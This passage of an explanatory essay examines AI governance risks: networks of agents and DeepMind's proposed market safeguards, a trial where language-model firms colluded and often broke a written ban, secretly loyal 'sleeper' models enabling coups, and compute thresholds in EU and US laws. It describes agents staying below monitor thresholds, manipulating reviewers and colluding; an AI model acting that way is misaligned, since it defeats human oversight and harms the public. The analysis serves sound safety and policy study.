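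The reasons for expecting such networks are mostly economic. A frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so firms buy cheaper models that are good enough. Developers adapt these to particular fields, which often makes them worse at everything else. Customers need a way to send each task to the right specialist, and agents can buy skills from one another. Shared standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, make it easier to connect agents to tools and to one another. Agents can also work together more easily than people, because they exchange information very quickly and one coordinator can deal with every member directly, without layers of managers.

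The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but it could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it if connecting them becomes nearly free. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork of agents might emerge gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better orchestrator.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) had already described general intelligence as a system of AI services, including one that develops new services, in which no single agent would need broad, long-term goals. In a review four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide these services, but that a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, though he still knew of no persuasive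 argument that they were safer or more valuable.

Single models have also improved since the DeepMind proposal, which cites evidence that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. By May 2026, METR had estimated that limit at 16 hours or more for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. This weakens the argument that one model cannot do the work, but not the argument that several cheaper models may do it for less.

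### What a test of one model would miss

A developer can test a model before releasing it and hold it back if it is dangerous, but a patchwork of agents that forms by itself has no developer to test it and no release to hold back. Suppose a dangerous task has four steps, and each of four agents can do a different step. A test that gives each agent the whole task will record four failures, even though the agents could complete it together.

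Tomašev and colleagues would therefore test groups of agents. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks any group can complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether some agents are forming a stable, closely connected core. People might also do narrow jobs for the network, such as physical work, while the agents set the objectives. Such a network could be generally capable in practice before AI could do everything alone.

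Groups of agents can also fail in ways that single agents cannot. According to *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The report lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely, including unequal information, an inability to make credible commitments, and competition that selects for harmful behaviour. Aligning each agent better with its own user does not remove any of these three conditions.

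### Markets with guarded exits

The DeepMind proposal has four layers: rules built into the markets where agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and outside regulation. The minimum standards include alignment, so the proposal supplements work on single models. Each agent must also resist attacks and stop when an authorised overseer tells it to. The overseer must also be able to find and stop any work the agent has delegated.

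Several layers protect well only if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four independently misses 10% of dangerous events, only one event in 10,000 gets past them all. But suppose each layer relies on an AI model's judgement, and the models share one verdict 39% of the time and judge independently otherwise, which would produce the error correlation Kohli measured. About 3.9% of dangerous events would then get through, nearly 400 times as many.

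The markets would have few connections to the internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Data would come in through approved gateways, and people would check payments, code and messages before they took effect outside. The operator would have to find and guard every way out, and the human check would be hard to maintain. If 10,000 agents each proposed 20 outside actions an hour, and a reviewer needed two minutes to check each action, the market would need about 6,700 reviewers working at any time. Checking only the riskiest 1% would take about 67 reviewers, but a program would have to choose which actions they checked. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

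The market's operator would separate agents by role so that, for example, an agent that runs code could not directly call one that reads private data. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if agents suddenly began making far more transactions, inventing tools unusually fast or taking over resources. The operator would also charge agents for harm to others. An agent that filled a shared database with redundant text would pay a higher fee, because this makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. To set such fees, the operator would have to estimate the harm, which is difficult for anything more complicated than duplicate text.

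Safety also costs money, and customers may choose careless agents if they are faster and cheaper. The proposed solution is a safety certificate that lets careful agents charge more. This works only if customers value the certificate and the tests behind it are sound.

### Identity, bonds and insurance

Every agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, and any agents it created would be tied to the same owner. An owner could not simply replace an agent that had broken the rules with a new one, and a committed minority of agents controlled by one person could not pass for thousands of unrelated agents. The operator would have to verify owners and detect when one owner was using several names.

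Agents with bad records would lose access to the market. Before taking on risky work, an agent would also have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an owner can gain $1,000 from cheating and the overseer catches one cheat in five. If the owner keeps the gain either way, the bond must exceed $5,000 for cheating to lose money on average. Poor detection therefore requires a larger bond, which could exclude small firms.

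Reputation also conflicts with Drexler's idea that people could prevent AI systems from colluding by having varied systems criticise one another's proposals with no memory of earlier dealings. A critic without that memory cannot return a favour, but agents that can look up one another's records can recognise partners who cooperated with them before, whether in honest work or in fraud.

Insurers would charge more for riskier agents and could refuse to cover those with poor controls. Insurers would need records showing who caused a loss and a law specifying who had to pay for it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest following company law, under which the firm is liable as a single body.

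Insurers would also have to know which agents are alike. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss in a year. It will pay an average of $10 million a year. If the agents fail independently, claims will rarely exceed $20 million. If all of them run on one model and fail together, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but a reserve of $100 million would be enough only if the agents fail independently.

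### Monitoring the whole and limiting its parts

Monitors would look for sudden jumps in what a group of agents can do, especially if the group was also gathering resources and coordinating more closely. They would have to keep track of agents even as people or other agents delete, copy and restart them. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep the alarm thresholds secret and vary them, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

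False alarms could be a problem. If one group in 100,000 is dangerous and the monitor wrongly flags one safe group in 1,000, investigators will face about 100 false alarms for every real one. The proposal assigns investigations to independent human overseers with AI tools. It also considers using weaker AI systems to watch stronger ones, as some control schemes do with trusted monitors, but calls for more research on the safety implications.

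The last safeguard limits how much power and computing capacity any agent, orchestrator, owner or group can acquire. Regulators could tax excessive accumulation and inspect anyone who seemed to be seeking power. To enforce the limit, they would have to know who controls whom. Ten firms that each have 5% of a market look harmless, but if one orchestrator makes their decisions, it controls half the market. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adapting methods for identifying powerful people in social networks and counting the tools and resources each agent can use.

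### One orchestrator and twenty specialists

Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could form without a central orchestrator. But where there is one, the whole network may depend on it. Suppose an orchestrator divides a job into twenty parts and gives each to a different specialist, then checks their work and corrects the mistakes it finds. Each of the 21 agents has an independent 2% chance of making a serious mistake. The job fails if any part is still wrong after the check, or if the orchestrator makes a serious mistake, such as dividing the job badly.

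| Specialists' mistakes that the orchestrator catches | Job fails | Job fails if the orchestrator makes no mistakes of its own | Job fails if the specialists make no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 33.2% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Without checks, the orchestrator is only one of 21 agents that can ruin the job, and perfecting it hardly helps. The twenty specialists together make twenty times as many mistakes as the orchestrator, so if it catches 95% of theirs, the ones it misses matter as much as its own. Above 95%, the orchestrator is the main cause of failure. With *n* specialists, the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, so an orchestrator with a hundred specialists would have to catch 99% of their mistakes before its own mattered as much.

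Capability matters because a more capable orchestrator will probably catch more mistakes. But its influence also comes from its position in the network, since an equally capable specialist that handled one part of the job would affect only that part.

In a weighted sum, the orchestrator can account for much of the variance even with a small share of control. Suppose the orchestrator and twenty specialists divide an investment budget, and their errors are independent. If the orchestrator decides 18% of the budget and the specialists decide equal shares of the rest, the orchestrator contributes about as much to the variance as all the specialists combined.

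A misaligned orchestrator can divide a harmful job into twenty parts that each look harmless, and twenty aligned specialists will do them. Telling every specialist the purpose of the whole job would make this harder, but the proposal's access rules would give each agent only the information its role requires. Safety researchers should therefore examine the orchestrators in such networks first, even if a specialist scores higher on general tests.

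The result changes again if all 21 agents run on one model and make exactly the same mistakes. The job then fails only 2% of the time, but when it fails, every part is wrong and the orchestrator doesn't notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that such a failure can look like success to a human overseer, because several agents have checked the work and all agree. In this case, correcting the model would help more than replacing the orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues mention a shared model as an advantage, since copies are less likely to work against one another, but that would also make it easier for them to collude.

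### When every agent does what its owner wants

A network can produce a result that nobody wants even if its members serve their owners faithfully. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued this in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which contains several scenarios in which humans go extinct without any single person or AI system causing it. In one scenario, companies automate their management and trade mainly with one another. They form a self-sufficient "production web" and eventually use up resources that people need to live.

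Critch blames competitive pressure, which stays much the same whichever companies take part. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, commenting as tkgilbert, wrote that the structure of the market explains such failures better than the actions of particular firms do.

For example, suppose ten firms let AI systems run their businesses, and each firm's board reviews the important decisions. A firm that drops the reviews acts faster and earns an extra $10 million a year, but costs each of its nine rivals $2 million. Dropping the reviews is more profitable for each firm whatever the others do, so a system that faithfully advised one board on profit would recommend it. But if all ten firms drop them, each gains $10 million and loses $18 million, which leaves every firm $8 million worse off and no board reviewing the important decisions.

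A good reply is that capable aligned systems could warn their boards about the race and negotiate an enforceable agreement to keep the reviews, which would be worth $8 million a year to each firm. They might also design better institutions than people have, in which case researchers could align single systems first and let those systems help with cooperation. This supports a version of premise 4 in which strong aligned systems repair the rules instead of fighting weaker systems.

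But the agreement has to come before boards tell their systems to stop asking for approval, because after that a board may no longer hear the warning. Small errors also add up without reviews. A system that does what its board would want 99.99% of the time has only a 37% chance of making 10,000 decisions without an error. And agents that are good at reaching agreements could use that skill to fix prices at their customers' expense.

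### A trial of enforced rules

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) responded to the DeepMind proposal in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*. They argue that agents that seem aligned in isolation can drift into collusion when they interact repeatedly. They propose public rules, with penalties and ways to regain good standing, so that agents gain the most by obeying.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this idea in a simulated market with two firms and two goods. A language model ran each firm and chose how much of each good to produce every round. The more of a good the firms produced, the lower its price. The firms could not exchange messages, but they could still collude by each concentrating on one good and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes.

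| Regime | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban in the agents' instructions | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

Under the last regime, a simple program with fixed thresholds checked for signs of collusion. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100%, and persistent offenders could lose the right to trade for several rounds. The program did not use a language model, so it could not share the agents' blind spots. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, which suggests that buying models from several developers would not have prevented the collusion.

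The drop in collusion is large, but the program fined firms based on how much each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each good, which were also two of the measures the researchers used to judge the result. The trial therefore shows that the agents responded to penalties, but it is weaker evidence that customers were better off. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also warn that agents might learn to exploit fixed thresholds. They tested only two firms at a time, with small or fast models such as GPT-5 Mini.

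The trial is also weaker evidence against single-agent alignment than it first appears. With no rules, the agents followed their instructions and still colluded, which supports the case for rules. But when their instructions included a written ban, they often broke it. A model that reliably obeyed the ban would not have divided the market, even without fines.

### Who would enforce the rules

Most of these safeguards need an operator with authority over every agent in the market. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an Australian government-funded report, distinguishes networks that one organisation governs, networks that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments where nobody has central authority. At each step, the organisation that deploys the agents has less power to apply controls. The DeepMind safeguards would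 be easiest to apply inside one company or on a shared platform. On the open internet, an owner who disliked the fees and inspections could trade in a market without them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest international agreements to eliminate such markets.

The operator would become very powerful, because it would keep the register of identities, set the thresholds and decide which agents could trade. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork of agents itself, might take over this system and disable it or use it as a weapon. The operator's influence would come from its legal and technical position, so even a simple program could have that influence.

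People could also lose influence even if an honest operator enforced every rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that incremental progress in AI, without any single transformative advance, could erode human influence over the economy and other basic institutions until it led to an existential catastrophe. No system would have to seize power. Companies and governments would have less reason to respond to people as they came to need them less.

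Regulators could miss this if they relied on limits on concentration. If a thousand AI-run companies each held 0.1% of the economy, the concentration index would be only 0.001, and every agent could be identified, insured and within its limits. People might still control almost none of the economy's decisions, so regulators would have to measure people's share of those decisions separately. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for such data as part of a wider effort to slow the growth of AI's influence and strengthen human influence through regulation, international coordination and changes to society.

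This slow loss of influence is not inevitable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies and governments still needed people for much of their work, people would keep some of their bargaining power.

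## A small group taking political power with AI that obeys it

People keep some bargaining power as long as governments and companies need their work. If AI could do that work, a few people who controlled it might take political power without anyone else's help. Solving alignment would not prevent this, because an AI that reliably does what its controllers intend will also help them if they intend to rule a country.

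In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs use three tests to separate this danger from ordinary inequality. AI must help one actor or a small group gain power, they must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the new order must be so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that became very rich through AI but still obeyed the courts would pass only the first test.

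### Why rulers have needed people who could refuse

Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers have always had to win the support of soldiers, police and officials, and have needed taxpayers who were willing to pay. Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could adapt to AI, though he writes only for himself. He thinks autonomous machines may soon replace the soldiers and police, software could replace many of the officials, and data centres could supply the revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that institutions in general have served human interests because they could not function without people.

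A rough calculation shows how much protection refusal can give. Suppose a general needs 50 officers to obey an illegal order, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 obey is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If 50 copies of one AI model replace the officers, and the model has the same 5% chance of refusing but every copy makes the same choice, the chance that all 50 obey is 95%. But if the developer has trained the model to refuse illegal orders, all 50 copies will refuse.

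Real officers base their decisions on what other officers do, and a coup can succeed once enough of them expect it to. That is why coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions. Even so, the plotters had to persuade those battalions, and any soldier they approached could have reported them.

A ruler also needs people after taking power. Strikes and civil disobedience work because power stations and ministries need people to run them. Dictators depend on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who might remove them, just as chief executives depend on boards and senior managers. Stead and Hobbs point out that loyal AI could weaken or replace this inner circle too, so even the people who helped a ruler take power might soon be unable to constrain him.

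### Three risk factors for a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They focus on systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. They identify three risk factors.

The first is AI that is loyal to individuals. A head of state might demand that military AI put his orders above the law, and rivalry with other countries could push an army to use such systems before it had proper safeguards. Loyal AI in civilian ministries could also carry out surveillance, censorship and propaganda that would otherwise need a large and willing staff, and so let an elected leader disable the opposition step by step.

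The second is hidden loyalty. If an AI company uses its AI systems to build its next model, the chief executive could tell them to make that model secretly loyal to him. The new model would do the same to its successor, and so on, until the army was using secretly loyal systems. He would have to give the instruction only once, and no human employee would need to know. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Inspectors would have the most trouble detecting this loyalty if the company's technology was well ahead of their own.

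The third is exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an AI. Even the lower figure is nearly eight times the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project, which 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* puts at 130,000. An executive who reserved these copies for himself could have them hack into an army's existing robots and drones, or design weapons without human engineers who might reveal the work.

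Some AI companies already give a few people most of the formal power. According to Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, SpaceX, which merged with the AI developer xAI, gives Elon Musk and other insiders shares with ten times the votes of ordinary ones. Someone who holds just over 9% of a company's equity in such shares can outvote the ordinary shareholders who own the rest. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, but the two boards share many members, so the foundation is a less independent check than its formal powers suggest.

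The risk factors also reinforce one another. A head of state with exclusive access could ask the AI how to get loyal AI into the army without alarming anyone, and a chief executive with the same access could use it to hide an AI's loyalty so well that no outsider would find it.

### Remedies and their limits

Davidson and colleagues propose remedies for developers and governments. The table lists the main ones beside the risk factor each most directly addresses.

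| Risk factor | What developers could do | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to individuals | Train models to follow the law and refuse to help with coups | Ban partisan uses of government AI, and let no one person direct enough military AI for a coup |
| Hidden loyalty | Audit models, training data and code, and secure them against senior executives as well as outsiders | Buy military AI from several suppliers |
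| Exclusive access | Share capabilities with several independent organisations, and disclose how the company uses its computing power | Build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive |

Buying AI from several suppliers gives only limited protection against a coup. If an army buys equal amounts from five companies, a hidden loyalty in one company's models still affects a fifth of its forces, which is far more than a few battalions. Past coups by small forces succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene, so to stop a coup, the other four fifths would have to be both willing and able to fight.

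A leader who wants power might also remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but they think some safeguards would be harder to remove than others. One person cannot cancel a legislature's oversight, or easily override terms of service that a supplier has built into its models. They add that some leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so a safeguard could prevent a coup before anyone had planned it.

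Their case for early action rests partly on self-interest. While nobody knows who would win, even the most powerful people have reason to support rules that would stop the others from taking power. A leader who becomes confident of winning no longer has that reason, so the rules are much easier to agree on now than after one company or country has pulled far ahead.

### Control without a coup

A few people could also end up making the important decisions while elections, courts and companies carried on as usual. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. Rivals, some of them Chinese, follow within months. The US government responds by merging all American AI development into one project under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers.

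By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and another company 60% of the country's computing power for AI. The council's models predict economic collapse and a Chinese victory if he does, and the proposal goes no further. By 2035, executives from the two companies could seize control of the council, but they don't need to, because their systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members see.

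Apex's three seats give it a third of the votes, but its influence is far larger because it supplies the information everyone else uses to decide how to vote. The AI in the story is aligned with Apex's executives, although the council believes it serves the council. The advisers might still pass a test of whether they followed instructions and gave useful answers.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, described a similar future in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In it, elections continue, and the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins. People accept this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else hears and believes.

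AI revenue could make governments depend less on their citizens, even if nobody planned it. At present, a government that looks after its people gets more productive workers, more tax and less risk of rebellion. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it would have a stronger financial reason to please those companies than to educate or protect everyone else. This would require an enormous economic shift, though. 80,000 Hours notes that no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

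### Why central control could become more efficient

Economists have another reason to expect AI to concentrate power. In 1945, Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and much of it is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection because it can turn local know-how into data that a head office can copy, and can process far more of that data than any human manager could.

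They use the example of a chain of cafés, in which either the local managers or headquarters could own the shops. A manager who owns her shop has an income to fall back on if talks with headquarters fail, so she has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. But if headquarters owns the shops, it can coordinate all of them.

Two numbers decide between these effects. The first, *λ*, is how many times as much a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs all the shops together. The second, *α*, is the fraction of that effort's value that she could obtain with her shop alone, compared with working with headquarters. In the model, a third of her incentive comes from what everyone produces together, a sixth from what she and headquarters could produce as a pair, and half from what she could produce alone. Central ownership multiplies the middle part by *λ* but removes the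 last part. It gives her the stronger incentive if

*λ*/6 > 1/6 + *α*/2, which simplifies to *λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the shops, so central ownership is more efficient whenever this condition holds. If a manager could get half as much alone, *λ* has to be above 2.5. If she could get only a tenth as much, 1.3 is enough.

This comparison applies only if headquarters can obtain the manager's knowledge. If it can't, as in Hayek's case, a shop is worth nothing without her, and local ownership is always more efficient. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think sales records, transcripts and sensors increasingly let a distant office know what only a shopkeeper once knew, such as which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream.

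They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. But much of it concerns older information technology, so it supports the direction of the predicted changes better than their size. They also describe conditions that could still favour decentralisation.

The same logic could apply inside a government. A regional official who alone understands her district can delay an order, apply it loosely or explain that it will not work. This is less open than a soldier's refusal, but probably much more common. If the central government can get equally good knowledge of the district from an AI, she loses the protection her knowledge gave her, even if she keeps her job.

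### How likely a very small group is to win

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what its controllers intend.

In most of these outcomes, the winners include a country's political leader. The likeliest ways for this to happen are that an autocracy takes the lead in AI from democratic countries, or that an elected leader allies with one of the top AI companies. Routes led by the head of an AI company come to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. nonplus rates these routes lower mainly because the government would probably notice the company's growing power and could step in.

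The other two routes have different obstacles. An autocracy would first have to overtake the United States, which now leads in AI, and would then face rivals with nuclear weapons. A democratic leader already commands the army, so they would not need to fight the state from outside. But they would need an AI company to cooperate, and would have to overcome courts, a legislature and, for as long as elections still mattered, voters.

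These numbers rest heavily on one person's judgement. nonplus combines gut estimates with a simple model, but the model's inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Small differences in such inputs can change the result a lot. If a route has four steps and each has a 50% chance of happening, given the earlier ones, the whole route has a chance of about 6%. Raising each step to 60% roughly doubles that to 13%, and few people could justify guessing 50% rather than 60%.

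The total also depends on the two assumptions. Someone who gave superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it did, would put the probability of this outcome at about 7%. The ranking of the routes seems more reliable than the total, because it depends mostly on the fact that governments, unlike companies, have armies.

A larger survey also found serious concern, but about the broader danger of power centralisation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 272 experts from late 2025. It used the Delphi method, so the experts rated 24 risks over the next five years anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. If organisations and governments added no new safeguards, power centralisation came fourth for expected severity, behind dangerous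 capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks. Even with practical safeguards, the experts gave it a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophe.

The Delphi study's results do not confirm the 23% figure. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than $100 billion in losses, which is a far lower bar than permanent rule by 25 people. It also covered only five years. On the other hand, its scale placed a global authoritarian regime that nobody could remove at the same level as a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that 100 million might be a closer match. The results are better evidence that experts rank this risk near the top than of its probability.

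### Governments, rivals and citizens

States have stopped a company that became too powerful before. Mukunda gives the example of the British East India Company in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bloomberg column translated into Bulgarian. The company minted coins, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Britain nationalised the company and took over its territory and army.

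The example also shows how slowly a government may act. The company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, more than 90 years before it was nationalised, and raised them during a famine that killed at least a million people. In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or received payments from it. A government that is able to stop a company may not want to, particularly if the company pays the people who would have to decide. When the British state did nationalise the company, it took over the company's power and did not return it to Indians.

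Another obstacle is that people who already have power will fight to keep it, as 80,000 Hours notes. Better AI does not automatically put anyone in charge of a ministry or an army. Coups in mature democracies are extremely rare. A group that took over one government would still face all the others, since no single institution makes every important decision today. This protection is weakest if AI has given one country overwhelming dominance, because a coup there could then decide who governs everyone.

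Cheap AI might also strengthen citizens. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) describes voters using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and against their earlier statements. Few people now have the time or expertise to do this. If it became routine, bad arguments would be less useful to politicians. But Page also describes a darker future close to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Checking also works only if the voters' agents are honest. That may not hold in the Apex story, where most people ask an assistant built by one of the merging companies whether the merger is a good idea.

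Giving everyone access to the best models would be the most direct way to end exclusive access, but it would also give access to people who want to commit mass murder. If one person in a million would use a model to attempt it, a model with 100 million users would have about 100 such users. A thousand vetted organisations with the same rate of bad intentions would have a 0.1% chance of including at least one. Davidson and colleagues therefore favour sharing capabilities with several independent organisations, which would prevent a monopoly without a public release.

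Releasing a model's weights might also spread less power than people expect. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that the best closed models may stay ahead of the open ones, and that making money from an open model still takes capital. A person who can run one copy of an excellent model has far less power than a company that can run ten million. Vincent and colleagues propose instead that journalists, researchers and other producers of information bargain collectively with AI companies over its use, which would give outsiders leverage because the companies need that information.

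### One leading project or several

These dangers conflict most directly in the choice between one leading AI project and several. Davidson and colleagues think the risk of a coup is significantly higher with a single project, though still serious with several. They advise governments not to centralise AI development unless they must do so to reduce other risks.

A single project would reduce other risks. It would have only one set of weights to guard against theft, and with no domestic competitor to outrun, it could pause for safety work more easily. The Delphi experts ranked competitive dynamics, the danger that a race leads developers to release unsafe systems, two places above power centralisation. They evidently feared both, although centralising development is the most obvious way to end a race.

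Several projects also mean several leaders who might try to seize power. Suppose each project's leader has an independent 10% chance of trying, and an attempt has a 50% chance of success if there is only one project. The overall risk with one project is then 5%. With five projects, the chance that at least one leader tries is 41%, so keeping the risk below 5% would require attempts to succeed less than about 12% of the time. The rivals and the government would together have to stop about seven attempts in eight.

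Rival AI projects might be able to stop such a group if they were close to it in capability. A rival's AI could find the hidden loyalty in the group's AI, warn the army or defend the systems under attack. Rivals probably could not stop the group if it was far ahead. Faster AI research can turn a lead of a few months into a very large one, so the number of companies is a poor guide to how well they check one another.

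Competition between AI companies is a better check on an ambitious chief executive than on an ambitious president. Mukunda describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense that began when the company refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons. A refusal like that can stop a government only if every other capable supplier also refuses. If each of five companies has an independent 80% chance of refusing an improper demand, the chance that all five refuse is only 33%.

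A single national project would not restore the lost protection, because the government would probably control it and could use its AI without asking. In the Apex story, the merger of all American projects gives a few executives their hold over the state. Davidson and colleagues would therefore require any such project to include safeguards against a coup in its plan from the start.

Control of a project can also be shared more widely than its development. One team could build the best model while the legislature, the courts and the executive each had full access to it. Hadshar told Qureshi in an 80,000 Hours interview that she would like several branches of government to have the best AI. A parliament could then examine a minister's plans with tools as good as the minister's. But all three branches would depend on one model, so a single hidden loyalty in it could compromise all of them.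 Audits of that model would have to be far better than if the branches used several models.

### Whom the strongest systems obey

Nearly all the premises of the case for aligning the strongest systems first could be true in these scenarios. A few systems hold most of the influence because they are capable, and they can restrain anything weaker, including everyone who opposes the new ruler. nonplus's 23% is already premised on successful alignment, so making AI more faithful to its controllers would not reduce it.

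Making AI reliably obedient might even increase the danger. Davidson and colleagues point out that people are less likely to attempt a coup with obviously misaligned systems, because those systems might turn on them. That reliability removes the deterrent. The most dangerous case is AI that only seems obedient, because the plotters could succeed and then lose power to their own systems.

But developers need many of the same skills to prevent a coup. Training a model to refuse an illegal order, even from the head of the company, is an alignment problem, and so is finding a hidden loyalty in one. Effort on the most capable models is very valuable if it goes into these tasks, and Cotra's proposal that models obey the law instead of the company depends on them. Somebody also has to choose what the models will refuse. If the chief executive or the president can change that choice alone, either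 of them can remove the refusal whenever they want.

Less capable models sometimes need examining too. Exclusive access to AI is dangerous only if the group's AI is better than everyone else's, so that risk comes from the most capable models. But a group could also build a loyal army of drones and robots to replace soldiers who might have refused to fire. These machines would have to be much better than today's, but they could still be a generation behind the best models. Safety researchers who chose systems by test scores could overlook them, so any system that takes over the work of soldiers, police or senior officials needs an audit of whom it obeys, regardless of its scores.

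## Laws and company rules that single out the most capable models

Governments and AI companies cannot examine every system, and most of their rules start with the largest or most capable models. The laws generally use training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, as a stand-in for capability. The companies' rules use tests of dangerous skills.

### Who the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes these as the most advanced models at a given time, or models with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which would take about a month on 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second. The Commission wrote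 that only a handful of companies made such models, although Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025.

A developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel (European Commission, *Article 51*). One criterion is the model's reach, and an annex to the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has 10,000 registered business users there. Because this criterion measures influence instead of capability, it could help the Commission designate a less capable model that thousands of firms rely on.

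Three American states use a higher threshold and add a test of the developer's size. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer and has some basic duties. A "large" frontier developer, whose corporate group had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, has many more. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) use the same two tests.

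| Law | Who has the fullest duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
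| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours | 1 January 2027, with the main duties from 2028 |

Developers usually offer the same model across the country, so the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### What a covered developer must do

In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. *General-Purpose AI Model Governance* also lists duties to report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

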